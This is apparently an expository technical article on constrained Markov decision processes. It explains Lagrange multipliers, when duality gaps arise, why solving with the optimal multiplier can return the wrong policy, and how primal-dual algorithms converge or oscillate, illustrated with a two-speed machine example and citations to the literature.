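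F(d) = 2 + 0.75d for d from 0 to 1.6, and F(d) = 3.2 for larger budgets

At d = 0.8, raising the budget by 0.1 therefore raises the best reward by 0.075. Above 1.6, the multiplier is 0.

Because the curve is concave, multiplying the multiplier by a large increase in d can overestimate the gain in reward but never underestimates it. Extending the slope of 0.75 from d = 0.8 to d = 2 gives a reward of 3.5, but the true value is 3.2. A large cut in d can lower the reward by more than the multiplier times the cut.

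With several budgets, the multiplier for one depends on the others. The driver with three routes earns 3 on the motorway, which uses fuel, 2 on the noisy road through town and 1 on the detour. When both the fuel and the noise budget are fully used, extra fuel lets the driver replace the detour with the motorway, so the multiplier for fuel is 2. The multiplier for noise is 1. Without the noise budget, extra fuel would let the driver replace the town road with the motorway, and the multiplier for fuel would be 1.

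The price also tells a designer what a safety margin costs. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* considers an agent that cannot see the full state and plans with its recent observations instead. This introduces an error δ, which shrinks as the agent uses a longer history. Tightening the budget by δ ensures that every policy feasible in the approximate model is feasible in reality. If the original problem has slack ξ, the optimal reward in the approximate model falls short of the true optimum by at most

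δ + 2δ / ((1 − γ)(ξ − 2δ))

The fraction is a change in budget times a bound on the multiplier. A small error can therefore have a large effect when the slack is small, and the bound applies only when ξ is greater than 2δ.

### Allowing only deterministic policies

If only deterministic policies are allowed, the best feasible reward falls but the dual value stays the same, because for every λ some deterministic policy already maximises the Lagrangian. For the two-speed machine, the resulting duality gap is 0.6 at d = 0.8 and almost 1.2 just below d = 1.6.

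Rozada and colleagues prove that deterministic policies leave no gap in continuous models if some policy satisfies the constraints with slack and no single state ever has positive probability, either at the start or after a transition. They consider the second condition mild because physical systems with continuous states usually have random disturbances. Under that condition, deterministic policies can achieve every combination of expected reward and cost that randomised ones can.

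To see why, suppose the two-speed machine had a sensor that showed a fresh random number between 0 and 1 at each step. The rule "run fast if the number is below 4/9" is deterministic, but it has the same reward and cost as the best randomised policy because the randomness comes from the state instead of the policy. Such a rule may have to treat almost identical states very differently, which can be hard to represent with a smooth function.

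### Policies with limited parameters

A neural network cannot represent every policy, so its optimal reward may be lower and its duality gap may not be zero. Paternain and colleagues use a number ε to measure how closely a network can approximate any policy. For every policy, some setting of the network's parameters must give action probabilities that differ from the policy's by at most ε in total in each state.

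These small differences accumulate, because different actions lead to different states. After t steps, the probabilities of being in each state and taking each action can differ by up to (t + 1)ε. With discounting, the two occupancy measures differ by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total. Converting shares of time to discounted totals adds another factor of 1/(1 − γ), so a reward or cost of at most B per step changes by at most

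e = Bε / (1 − γ)²

Suppose we tighten the budget by e and take the best policy for the tighter problem. The network can represent a policy close enough to this one to stay within the original budget and lose at most e in reward. Tightening the budget lowers the optimal reward by at most λ_e × e, where λ_e is the multiplier of the tighter problem. The network's best feasible reward is therefore within (1 + λ_e)e of the true optimum. The network's dual value lies between that reward and the true optimum, so it is also within (1 + λ_e)e of the optimum.

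Paternain and colleagues print the bound with only one factor of 1/(1 − γ), but their own result on occupancy measures implies two for unscaled returns. The second factor makes a large difference over long horizons. With B = 1 and ε = 0.001, e is 0.1 when γ = 0.9, where the highest possible return is 10. When γ = 0.99, e is 10 and the highest possible return is 100.

They also point out that many networks in use do not satisfy the assumption, because these networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. For example, a policy of this kind cannot choose equally between steering left and right around an obstacle without also giving some probability to driving into it. Adding neurons does not help, because the limitation is the form of the distribution.

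In a small experiment from 2019, Paternain and colleagues had an agent cross a grid by one of two bridges and required it to avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. The duality gap nearly vanished when they maximised the Lagrangian exactly. They then forced groups of neighbouring cells to share action probabilities, and the gap grew with the size of the groups. With very large groups, the agent never learned to reach the goal.

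### Worst-case transitions

In a robust CMDP, the transition probabilities can be anything within a given set, and a policy must meet its constraints under the worst of them. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) explains that the usual proof that the problem and its dual have the same value fails here because the occupancy measures under worst-case transitions need not form a convex set. Maximising the Lagrangian is also harder, because it requires finding each policy's worst-case transitions.

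*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a strict gap. There are two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, and the discount factor is γ = ½. One action keeps the agent in A. The other keeps it there with probability p and otherwise moves it to B for one step. We know only that p lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Each step in A earns a reward of 1, and each step in B earns one unit of a utility that must reach a threshold.

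The worst case for the reward is p = 0.25, when the agent leaves A most often, and the worst case for the utility is p = 0.75. If p were known, reward and utility would trade off along a straight line, as in the two-speed machine. Evaluating each at its own worst case bends this line downwards.

No policy can meet the threshold of 1 that Ma and colleagues use in their numerical illustration, because none guarantees a utility above 2/9. Their formulas still show a duality gap at a threshold of 0.1. There, the best stationary policy takes the risky action with probability 0.42 and guarantees a reward of 1.727, while the dual value is 1.755. The gap of 0.027 is small, but it shows that strong duality can fail.

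The agent can close this gap by choosing its policy at random before the run. If it commits to the risky action for the whole run with probability 0.45, and otherwise always stays in A, it guarantees a utility of 0.1 and a reward of 1.755. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) proves more generally that allowing such mixture policies restores strong duality if Slater's condition holds. Ma and colleagues object that this changes the problem, since the usual definition allows only policies that choose their actions state by state. Both results are correct, and which one matters depends on whether the operator can accept a random choice of policy before the run.

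### Peak costs

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found a much larger gap with their value V, which stands in for the highest cost of a run. Their example has γ = 0.9 and a single state with two actions. Stopping earns 4 at no cost and ends the run. Continuing earns 8, has a cost of ½ and returns to the same state. The limit on V is 0.4.

A stationary policy that stops with probability p at each step has V = (1 − p)/2, so p must be at least 0.2 to keep V within the limit of 0.4. The best choice is p = 0.2, which earns 25.7 because the run soon ends. Always continuing earns 80 with V = ½, and always stopping earns 4 with V = 0. On a plot of earnings against V, the line joining these two points has a height of 64.8 at V = 0.4, which is the dual value. The gap is 39.1, more than the best stationary policy earns.

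Here too, choosing a policy at random before the run achieves the dual value. Continuing forever with probability 0.8 and stopping at once with probability 0.2 earns 64.8, and the average of V is exactly 0.4. In an ordinary CMDP, some stationary policy could match this random choice, because only the occupancy measure matters. Here V is not linear in the occupancy measure, so a stationary policy with the same share of continuing steps does not have the same average V.

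The example concerns V, not the peak cost itself. Limiting the peak to 0.4 in every run would rule out continuing and leave a reward of 4. The example's duality gap is still relevant to the Lagrangian methods that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues criticise, because those methods penalise V.

### Tail risk

When the limit applies to the average cost of the worst runs, tossing a coin between two policies can cost more than the average of their two costs. In the two-speed machine, the worst half of runs has an average cost of 0 under always slow and 1.8 under always fast. A fair coin toss between the two gives 1.6, not the midpoint of 0.9, because the worst half then contains every always-fast run. Step 1 of the proof from the reward–budget curve therefore fails.

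Lee and colleagues avoid this difficulty by limiting the worst steps instead of the worst runs. When the auxiliary number ν in their tail average is fixed, the problem is an ordinary CMDP with a modified cost, so strong duality holds under Slater's condition. They therefore swap only the order of optimizing over the policy and the multiplier, and keep the search for the best ν outside both. If the objective and several constraints all use tail averages, each has its own ν.

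This partial relaxation is exact if Slater's condition holds at every ν in a closed, bounded and convex set that has more than one point and includes the best ν. Checking the condition at a single convenient ν is not enough, because the modified cost overstates the tail average when ν is poorly chosen, so a policy with slack under the true limit may have none under the modified one. The assumption is also hard to verify before solving the problem, since the best ν is not yet known.

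## Does the right multiplier give the right policy?

The optimal policy maximises the Lagrangian at the best multiplier λ*. With the multiplier fixed, this is an ordinary MDP in which we maximise the expected discounted sum of a single reward, r − λ*c. We can therefore find λ* from the dual problem and give this reward to a standard solver, but the policy it returns may not solve the constrained problem.

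In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Csaba Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that solving an ordinary MDP with the right multiplier also solves the CMDP. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so the solver may return one. But in some CMDPs every deterministic policy is infeasible or suboptimal, so a deterministic answer is wrong. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, likewise warn against treating the problem as a standard MDP with a fixed multiplier, "even the optimal one".

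### A tie between all policies

In the two-speed machine with a budget of 0.8, the two speeds tie at λ* = 0.75, so every policy has a scalarised value of 2. A solver that breaks ties by taking the first action listed returns either always slow or always fast, depending on the order of the list. Always fast uses twice the budget, and always slow earns 2, while the best policy within the budget earns 2.6.

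No solver could break this tie correctly from the reward r − 0.75c alone, because it does not include the budget. The best multiplier is 0.75 for every budget between 0 and 1.6. Budgets of 0.3 and 1.2 therefore give the same ordinary MDP, although the best rewards achievable within them are 2.225 and 2.9, respectively.

When there is no duality gap, a policy is optimal if and only if it maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, stays within the budget and satisfies complementary slackness. Solving the MDP with reward r − λ*c ensures only that the policy maximises the Lagrangian. If λ* is positive, we still have to find a maximiser whose cost is exactly d.

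With one budget, an optimal policy is easy to recover after finding the multiplier. *Age of Information Analysis for Dynamic Spectrum Sharing* (2020) writes it as a random mixture of the best policies at two multipliers. The budget determines the proportions. For the machine, the best policy is to always run fast when the multiplier is just below 0.75 and to always run slow when it is just above. Choosing between these two policies by a fair coin toss before the run is optimal under the budget.

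Szepesvári compares the problem to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move with probability 1/3, Alice's expected winnings are zero even if she always plays rock. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and win every round. He has nothing to gain from switching only if Alice also plays each move with probability 1/3. Similarly, all policies for the machine have the same L when the multiplier is 0.75, but the player who sets the multiplier has nothing to gain from changing it only if the policy's cost is exactly 0.8.

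### The monitoring example

In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues describe an agent that moves between three regions, R0, R1 and R2. From R0 it must go to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R1 and R2. Subject to that, it should spend as much time as possible in R0. It does best by spending a third of its time in each region, for example by choosing between its two available actions with equal probability at every step.

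Apart from a constant, the Lagrangian pays 1 for each step in R0, λ₁ for each step in R1 and λ₂ for each step in R2. These are the main cases, leaving out those that only swap R1 and R2:

| Weights | Best behaviour | Shares of time in R0, R1 and R2 |
|---|---|---|
| λ₂ < λ₁ < 1 | Alternate between R0 and R1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| λ₁ > 1 and λ₁ > λ₂ | Stay in R1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 | Anything | Any achievable shares |

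Equal weights below 1 also fail. The agent then spends half its time in R0, so at least one of R1 and R2 gets a quarter or less. The best multipliers, λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, are the only ones that make the optimal policy a maximiser. But every step then earns 1 wherever the agent is, so every policy is a maximiser, and finding an optimal one among them still requires solving the original problem.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also simulated a task with requirements but no reward. The agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. If some policy meets all four requirements with slack, the bound from Slater's condition implies that the best multipliers are all zero. The scalarised reward is then zero for every action in every state, so a solver can't use it to tell one policy from another.

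### Adding the multiplier to the state

Their remedy is to make the multiplier part of the state and to keep updating it while the agent is in use. The method has two phases:

1. In training, the agent learns a policy that chooses actions from both the state s and the multiplier λ. It practises with many values of λ and learns to maximise the scalarised reward for each. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.
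2. In deployment, λ starts at 0. After each block of steps, called an epoch, the agent compares its average cost per step with the limit. It raises λ if the cost was too high and lowers λ if there was budget to spare, but never below zero. The policy itself no longer changes.

Suppose the two-speed machine runs for years and its average cost per step must not exceed 1/3. Always fast has an average cost of 2/3, because the machine is Down a third of the time, and earns 4/3 per step. Always slow has no cost and earns 1 per step. The two policies tie at λ = ½. Suppose also that the epochs are long enough to measure these averages accurately, and that λ rises by 0.12 after a fast epoch and falls by 0.12 after a slow one. Starting at 0, λ reaches 0.60 after five fast epochs. The machine then runs slow for one epoch, λ falls to 0.48, and fast and slow epochs alternate from then on. The average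 cost approaches 1/3 and the average reward approaches the optimum, 7/6.

The multiplier acts as a memory because it is proportional to the total overspend so far, as long as it has not been clipped at zero. The machine switches speeds according to the multiplier, so it does not have to randomise.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that with this method every constraint holds in the long run with probability 1, whereas a CMDP requires only that the constraints hold on average over runs. The proof assumes that some policy meets every constraint with slack, that the constrained quantities are bounded, and that each epoch gives an unbiased estimate of the long-run average. With one constraint, the expected long-run reward is also within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where η is the multiplier's step size and B is the largest possible difference between a single step's cost and the limit. In their 2021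 simulation of the four regions, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

The theorem does not imply that the agent ever has an optimal policy. If the operator froze λ at 0.48 or 0.60, the machine would always run fast or always run slow. The updates have to continue as long as the agent is in use.

The guarantee also applies only to long-run averages, not to discounted costs. In the original machine, with γ = ½ and a budget of 0.8, the machine runs fast at step 0 when λ = 0. This costs 1, which is already over the budget, and running slow afterwards cannot reduce it. In a long-run average, the effect of an early excess shrinks as it is spread over more steps.

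*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) extends the method to several agents that coordinate through repeated rounds of communication. According to the paper, more rounds, a better-connected network, a smaller step size and more expressive policies reduce constraint violations towards zero. Its experiments use a fixed step size, so the average multiplier stays near λ* but need not converge to it.

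### When is a fixed price enough?

Fixing the multiplier at λ* gives the right policy if the Lagrangian has only one maximiser, since the optimal policy is always among the maximisers. The earlier example, with a single state, actions from 0 to 1, reward a and cost a², meets this condition. The scalarised reward a − λa² has a single maximum at a = 1/(2λ). For a budget of 0.02, the best multiplier is 5, which gives a = 0.1 and an expected discounted cost of exactly 0.02. The solver finds the right policy because the reward–budget curve bends, so a line with slope 5 touches it at only one point.

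In a finite CMDP, a unique maximiser must be deterministic, and if λ* is positive, its cost must equal the budget. For example, if the machine's budget is 1.6, the always-fast policy is the only maximiser at any multiplier below 0.75, and it uses the whole budget. A budget set by a contract or a safety rule will rarely equal the cost of a deterministic policy. When it doesn't, a bonus for randomness like the one in Lu and colleagues' algorithm can remove the ties between maximisers.

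A fixed multiplier can also be enough when the constraint is slack. λ* is then 0, and the solver maximises reward alone. But if two policies earn the same maximum reward and only one is within the budget, a multiplier of zero does not distinguish them. In a finite problem with one budget, a sufficiently small positive multiplier breaks the tie in favour of the policy within the budget.

*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) mentions another exception, which is when the threshold is close to its highest or lowest possible value. They argue that one reward then dominates, so the solution is close to the best policy for that reward alone. The two-speed machine only partly supports this. With a budget of 0.01, always slow earns 2, very close to the optimum of 2.0075. But λ* is still 0.75, where always fast solves the relaxed problem equally well, so only a multiplier above λ*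 guarantees always slow.

### Are the two problems equivalent?

Many papers call a CMDP equivalent to its Lagrangian form. Whether this is correct depends on whether the multiplier can still change with the policy. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this claim about the max-min form, where the multiplier is chosen after the policy. The claim is correct because, if the policy is infeasible, increasing the multiplier lowers the Lagrangian without limit.

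Tessler and colleagues call the min-max form, in which the multiplier is chosen first, equivalent to the CMDP. The two have the same value if there is no duality gap, but the maximisers at λ* may include policies that do not solve the CMDP. Tessler and colleagues also write that the solution converges to that of the CMDP as λ increases. This does not happen in the machine example, where every λ above 0.75 gives the always-slow policy, which is feasible but earns 0.6 less than the optimum.

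*Structure-Aware Stochastic Control for Transmission Scheduling* (2010) claims a similar equivalence and searches for λ* by repeated updates. It argues that the updates converge because the best policy's cost is a piecewise linear, convex function of λ. In the machine example, the dual function has that shape, but the cost jumps from 1.6 to 0 at λ = 0.75. The search can still find λ*, but a solver that returns only deterministic policies will never produce one with a cost of 0.8.

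According to *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019), the multiplier at convergence is "exactly the desired trade-off between reward and cost". This is true of the exchange rate between them, which in the machine example is 0.75 units of reward per unit of cost. But the rate does not determine how much cost the policy should incur.

In 2019, Paternain and colleagues claimed a weaker form of equivalence, that the constrained problem and the problem with hand-set weights have the same Pareto front. This front consists of the trade-offs where reward cannot rise without cost rising too. For the machine, it is the sloping part of the reward–budget curve. Every point on it maximises some weighted sum, but a solver that returns deterministic policies finds only the two ends. In 2021, the same four researchers used the monitoring example to show that the two problems are not equivalent.

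A quadratic penalty can break the tie. For a positive number ρ, the augmented Lagrangian is

J_r(π) − ( max{0, λ + ρ(J_c(π) − d)}² − λ² ) / (2ρ)

With λ = 0.75 and ρ = 1, policies for the machine whose cost is exactly 0.8 still score 2.6, but always fast and always slow each score only about 2.28. The drawback is that the problem is no longer an ordinary MDP, because the square of an expected total is not a sum of single-step rewards.

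*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) applies such a penalty to the expected future cost of each action and concludes that the penalty preserves the optimal policy. The argument requires that this cost stay within the limit for every action the optimal policy uses. The machine's 4/9 policy does not meet this condition. From Working, its expected cost is 1.3 after choosing fast and 0.4 after choosing slow, and only their probability-weighted average equals 0.8.

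### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of a single scalar reward. Szepesvári shows that one cannot in general turn a CMDP into an ordinary MDP with the same states and actions, and concludes that the hypothesis is limiting for problems with constraints on expected values. He also reads the hypothesis as advice to study problems with one objective first. That advice still holds, because Lagrangian methods use algorithms for ordinary MDPs as components.

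*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) considers goals that are convex functions of the occupancy measure, a class that includes constrained problems. It proves that for some of these goals, no fixed reward has the same set of optimal policies. For example, when the goal is to spread time as evenly as possible over states and actions, every deterministic policy can be suboptimal.

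A single reward can still give the right policy on a larger set of states. Suppose the machine's state also records whether the first step is over. A reward of 1 for every step that follows the plan "slow once, then always fast" makes this plan the only optimal policy, and the plan solves the CMDP. But the designer must already know the solution to write down this reward.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask which goals a single reward can express. They define a goal as a preference order over probability distributions of histories. A reward that depends only on the latest observation and action, with a discount factor that may also depend on them, can express this order if and only if the order satisfies five axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The fifth requires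 that putting the same observation and action before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by the discount factor for that observation and action.

Independence means that if you prefer A to B, you must also prefer a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C. Bowling and colleagues show with four short histories that a constrained objective can violate this axiom, and the two-speed machine violates it too. With a budget of 0.8, the operator prefers always slow (A) to always fast (B), because only always slow is feasible. If C is also always slow, the toss between A and C still earns 2, but the toss between B and C is feasible and earns 2.6, so the operator now prefers the toss that includes B.

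Continuity fails as well. It requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some weighted coin toss between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be an optimal policy, let B always choose slow, and let C always choose fast. Any toss that gives C a positive probability exceeds the budget, so it is worse than B. A toss that gives C zero probability is just A, which is better than B, so no toss is exactly as good as B. The paper's example of this failure wrongly labels a history infeasible when the paper's own table shows that it meets the constraint, but the conclusion is right.

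A defender of the hypothesis can reply that an objective which violates these axioms is not a coherent goal. Someone who rejects the always-fast policy should not accept it just because a coin chose it. The objection is reasonable for a single machine, since the operator may know after the toss that the run will exceed the budget. It is much weaker for a company that limits the total wear on thousands of machines. There, the toss means that half the machines run fast, and whether one more fast machine is acceptable depends on what the others are doing.

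*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues against the hypothesis from the failure of independence. In its example, an animal that gathers food while keeping risk within a survival budget may have to forage at random, say half the time. The need for randomness is the weaker part of this argument, because a deterministic rule that depends on time can sometimes do equally well, as it does in the machine. The example also assumes that the animal has a limit on its expected risk, whereas a single reward is enough if the animal only weighs risk against food.

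Zahavy and colleagues defend a single reward in another way, by letting it change over time. In their method, one player repeatedly adjusts the reward while the other learns to maximise it, and the average of the resulting policies' occupancy measures converges to a solution. Sutton's wording does not require a fixed reward, so the method is compatible with a literal reading of the hypothesis. But for a CMDP, the rule that adjusts the reward must include the budget, so the designer still has to specify a constraint even though the agent receives only a single reward.

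## Which algorithms find the saddle point, and what do they guarantee?

All policies for the two-speed machine have the same Lagrangian value at the optimal multiplier of 0.75, so an algorithm has to find the right policy as well as the right multiplier. Most Lagrangian algorithms repeatedly improve the policy at the current multiplier, compare the policy's cost with the budget, and adjust the multiplier. They differ in how far they improve the policy before each adjustment and in which policy they return.

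### Dual descent

Dual descent moves the price downhill on the dual function D, whose slope at λ is d − J_c(π_λ). It starts with λ = 0 and a step size η, and each round has three steps:

1. Find a policy π that maximises the scalarised reward r − λc.
2. Measure its expected discounted cost J_c(π).
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d)).

On the two-speed machine, with d = 0.8 and η = 0.25, the first six rounds go as follows:

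| Round | Price λ | Best policy | Its cost | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | always fast | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | always fast | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | always fast | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | always fast | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.8 | always slow | 0 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.6 | always fast | 1.6 | 0.8 |

From round 4 on, the multiplier alternates between 0.6 and 0.8, and the policy switches between always choosing fast and always choosing slow. A smaller η would keep the multiplier closer to 0.75, but the policy would still switch whenever the multiplier crossed that value.

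Mixing the policies works much better than using any one of them. In the first 100 rounds, the algorithm picks "always fast" 52 times and "always slow" 48 times. The mixture that weights these rounds equally has a cost of 0.832 and a reward of 2.624. After 1,000 rounds, the mixture's cost is 0.803.

### Why the mixture is nearly optimal

Let π_t and λ_t be the policy and Lagrange multiplier in round t, and let g_t = J_c(π_t) − d be the constraint violation. Suppose that |g_t| ≤ G in every round, and let J* be the best reward achievable under the constraint. The mixture's reward and constraint violation are averages over the T rounds, and the proof bounds each in turn.

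Clipping the multiplier at zero can only raise it, so λ_{t+1} ≥ λ_t + ηg_t. Summing this inequality over all T rounds, starting from λ_1 = 0, shows that the average constraint violation is at most λ_{T+1}/(ηT).

**Reward.** Since π_t maximises the Lagrangian at λ_t, weak duality gives J_r(π_t) − λ_t g_t = D(λ_t) ≥ J*. The reward in round t is therefore at least J* + λ_t g_t. To bound the last term, square the price update:

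λ_{t+1}² ≤ λ_t² + 2ηλ_t g_t + η²G²

Summing this over the rounds shows that the average of λ_t g_t is at least −ηG²/2, because a squared multiplier is never negative. The mixture's return is therefore at least J* − ηG²/2.

The bound on the constraint violation is useful only if the multiplier stays bounded, which Slater's condition guarantees. Suppose a policy π₀ satisfies the constraint with slack ξ, and no policy's reward exceeds that of π₀ by more than M. Since the Lagrangian at λ_t is at least as large for π_t as for π₀, we have λ_t(g_t + ξ) ≤ M. Once the multiplier reaches M/ξ, g_t cannot be positive, so the multiplier stops rising. Each update adds at most ηG, so the multiplier never exceeds M/ξ + ηG.

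With η = 1/√T, the shortfall in reward and the overspend both shrink in proportion to 1/√T, so reaching an accuracy of ε takes about 1/ε² rounds. For the machine, G = 0.8, M = 1.2 and ξ = 0.8, so the proof guarantees a reward of at least 2.52 and, after 100 rounds, an overspend of at most 0.068. The actual overspend is 0.032.

Moskovitz and colleagues explain a more general theorem that doesn't require either player to find a perfect response. If both players in a game like this one use "no-regret" methods, their average choices converge to a saddle point. A no-regret method does as well on average, in the long run, as the best fixed choice in hindsight.

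### One policy step per price step

Dual descent solves a whole MDP in every round. A primal-dual method instead takes one step to improve the policy, then one step to adjust the Lagrange multiplier. Each round takes much less computation, but the method is harder to analyse because the Lagrangian is not concave in the action probabilities.

*Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* proves that one such method works anyway. A policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises its return fastest. The natural policy gradient measures the size of a change by its effect on the action probabilities instead of the parameters. If the policy has a separate parameter for each action in each state, the update is

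new π(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) × exp( α A(s,a) )

where α is a step size. The advantage A(s,a) is the extra scalarised return from taking action a now and following π afterwards, compared with following π from the start. The price changes as in dual descent, but the method also caps it at 2/((1 − γ)ξ).

For rewards and utilities between 0 and 1, the average shortfall in reward after T steps is at most 7/((1 − γ)²√T). The average constraint violation also falls as 1/√T, so the method needs about 1/ε² steps to bring both within ε, like dual descent. Neither bound depends on the number of states or actions. But the constants are large. With γ = 0.9, where the highest possible return is 10, guaranteeing an average shortfall of at most 0.1 takes 49 million steps. The theorem also assumes exact values for every policy. If the algorithm has to estimate them from simulated runs, it needs about 1/ε⁴ runs.

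For the ordinary policy gradient, the same paper proves only a rate of 1/T^(1/4). The bound grows with the number of states and actions and requires a starting policy that earns at least J*.

These guarantees concern averages, and the individual policies can keep circling the optimum. In the two-speed machine, the advantage of fast over slow is

A(Working, fast) − A(Working, slow) = (0.75 − λ)(1 − J_c(π)/8)

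The second factor is always positive, because no policy has a cost above 1.6. The probability of running fast therefore rises whenever the multiplier is below 0.75, and the multiplier rises whenever the cost is above 0.8. Suppose the probability and the multiplier both start low. The probability rises until the policy exceeds the budget, and then the multiplier starts to rise too. Once the multiplier passes 0.75, the probability begins to fall, but the policy is still over budget, so the multiplier keeps rising. By the time the cost is back to 0.8, the multiplier is far above 0.75, so the probability keeps falling. The same process then happens in reverse.

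The policy and the Lagrange multiplier would follow the same loop forever if the steps were infinitely small, but finite steps make them spiral outwards, because each step follows a tangent to the loop and ends outside it. The spiral grows until the multiplier reaches one of its bounds.

Lu and colleagues found this kind of oscillation in an even simpler problem from 2026. It has one state and two actions. The first action earns the reward and the second earns the utility. The utility must be at least 0.7, so the best policy chooses the second action 70% of the time. The natural policy gradient method was still oscillating around this policy after 1,000 steps.

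### What the average leaves out

Deploying the mixture would avoid the problem, but it has drawbacks. The algorithm must store every policy it produces. If each is a neural network with ten million parameters, 1,000 of them take up about 40 gigabytes. Lu and colleagues also point out that the constraint holds only on average over the random choice of policy. An operator who permanently installs one policy drawn from the machine's 100-round mixture has a 52% chance of exceeding the budget by a factor of two.

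Averaging the policies into a single one is not straightforward either. Running fast with probability 1/2 at each working step, for example, would exceed the machine's budget. The correct method averages occupancy measures, which are hard to compute in large problems. Moskovitz and colleagues add that averaging neural network parameters is ineffective.

The same issue affects how researchers measure an agent that learns while it operates. Regret is the agent's total shortfall over all the episodes so far. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish two versions of it for the constraint. In the notation used here, they are

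weak regret = Σ (J_c(π_k) − d)

strong regret = Σ max(0, J_c(π_k) − d)

where the sums run over the episodes k. In weak regret, an episode below the budget cancels an overspend in another. If each round of dual descent on the machine counts as an episode, the weak regret is 3.2 after 100 rounds and still 3.2 after 1,000. The strong regret is 41.6 after 100 rounds and 401.6 after 1,000, so it grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Judged by weak regret, the algorithm looks almost perfect, even though half its policies cost twice the budget.

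A bound on strong regret rules this out. If the strong regret after K episodes is at most B√K, then at most B√K/ε episodes can overspend by ε or more, and the fraction of such episodes tends to zero as K grows. Any single episode, including the last, can still overspend by that much.

According to Müller and colleagues, Efroni and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that linear programming methods could achieve such a bound but the Lagrangian methods of the time could not. Müller and colleagues' Lagrangian method achieves strong regret of order √K for problems with finitely many states and episodes of fixed length. It uses an augmented Lagrangian, whose quadratic penalty removes the tie between policies. The method needs a stronger assumption, which is that the agent already has a policy that meets every budget with slack and knows a lower bound on that slack. The agent first runs this policy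 repeatedly to learn about the environment. The assumption is reasonable for a racing car that can always drive slowly, but less so where nobody knows a safe policy in advance. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) also obtains strong regret of order √T over T episodes, with a method that improves the policy step by step.

### Should the price or the policy move slowly?

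Another approach, called timescale separation, changes one variable much more slowly than the other, so that the fast one can adjust fully to each value of the slow one. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) lists primal-dual methods that use this approach from as early as 2002.

Most papers update the Lagrange multiplier more slowly than the policy. In *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024), for example, the ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's tends to zero. The multiplier is then almost constant while the policy improves, so the policy is optimized for an ordinary MDP, and the multiplier slowly descends the dual function.

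In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári argues that updating the Lagrange multiplier more slowly than the policy "just cannot work" and that the policy has to be the slow variable. His example has one state and two actions. The goal is to take the first action as rarely as possible, but with probability at least 1/2. At step k, the slow variable has a step size of 1/k and the fast one 1/√k. When the multiplier is slow, it converges, but the probability of the first action keeps swinging between 0 and 1. That probability converges to 1/2 when the policy is slow, though the multiplier keeps oscillating.

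A policy that updates slowly relative to the multiplier can settle because the multiplier changes before the policy fully responds to it. When the policy's cost is over the limit, the multiplier rises quickly and the updates reduce cost. When the cost is under the limit, the multiplier falls quickly and the updates go back to increasing reward. Each update changes the policy only slightly, so its cost stays close to the limit. Some methods do much the same without a multiplier, increasing reward while the cost is within a slightly relaxed limit and reducing cost when it is not.

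Szepesvári's positive argument is less secure than his negative one. He derives the method from Danskin's theorem but notes that the Lagrangian does not satisfy the theorem's conditions. For example, the optimal Lagrange multiplier is infinite for a policy that violates the constraint. He also writes that he has seen no complete analysis of the method and finds its slow convergence worrying in such a simple problem.

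His objection to changing the multiplier slowly is correct for the two-speed machine, where the best policy jumps from always fast to always slow when the multiplier reaches 0.75. But "cannot" is too strong in general. The proof in the multi-agent paper assumes that each multiplier has a unique policy response, which changes continuously with the multiplier. The earlier example with reward a and cost a² meets this assumption, since the best action is 1/(2λ). A slowly changing multiplier does lead to the right policy there. The assumption fails in every finite CMDP whose optimal policy has to randomise, unless the algorithm changes the objective.

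Separating the timescales also causes practical problems, whichever variable is slow. Ding and colleagues object that a method proven to converge eventually can still progress arbitrarily slowly and oscillate widely in any finite time, and that these methods are hard to tune. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that gradient methods for such games can be sensitive to the ratio of the two step sizes.

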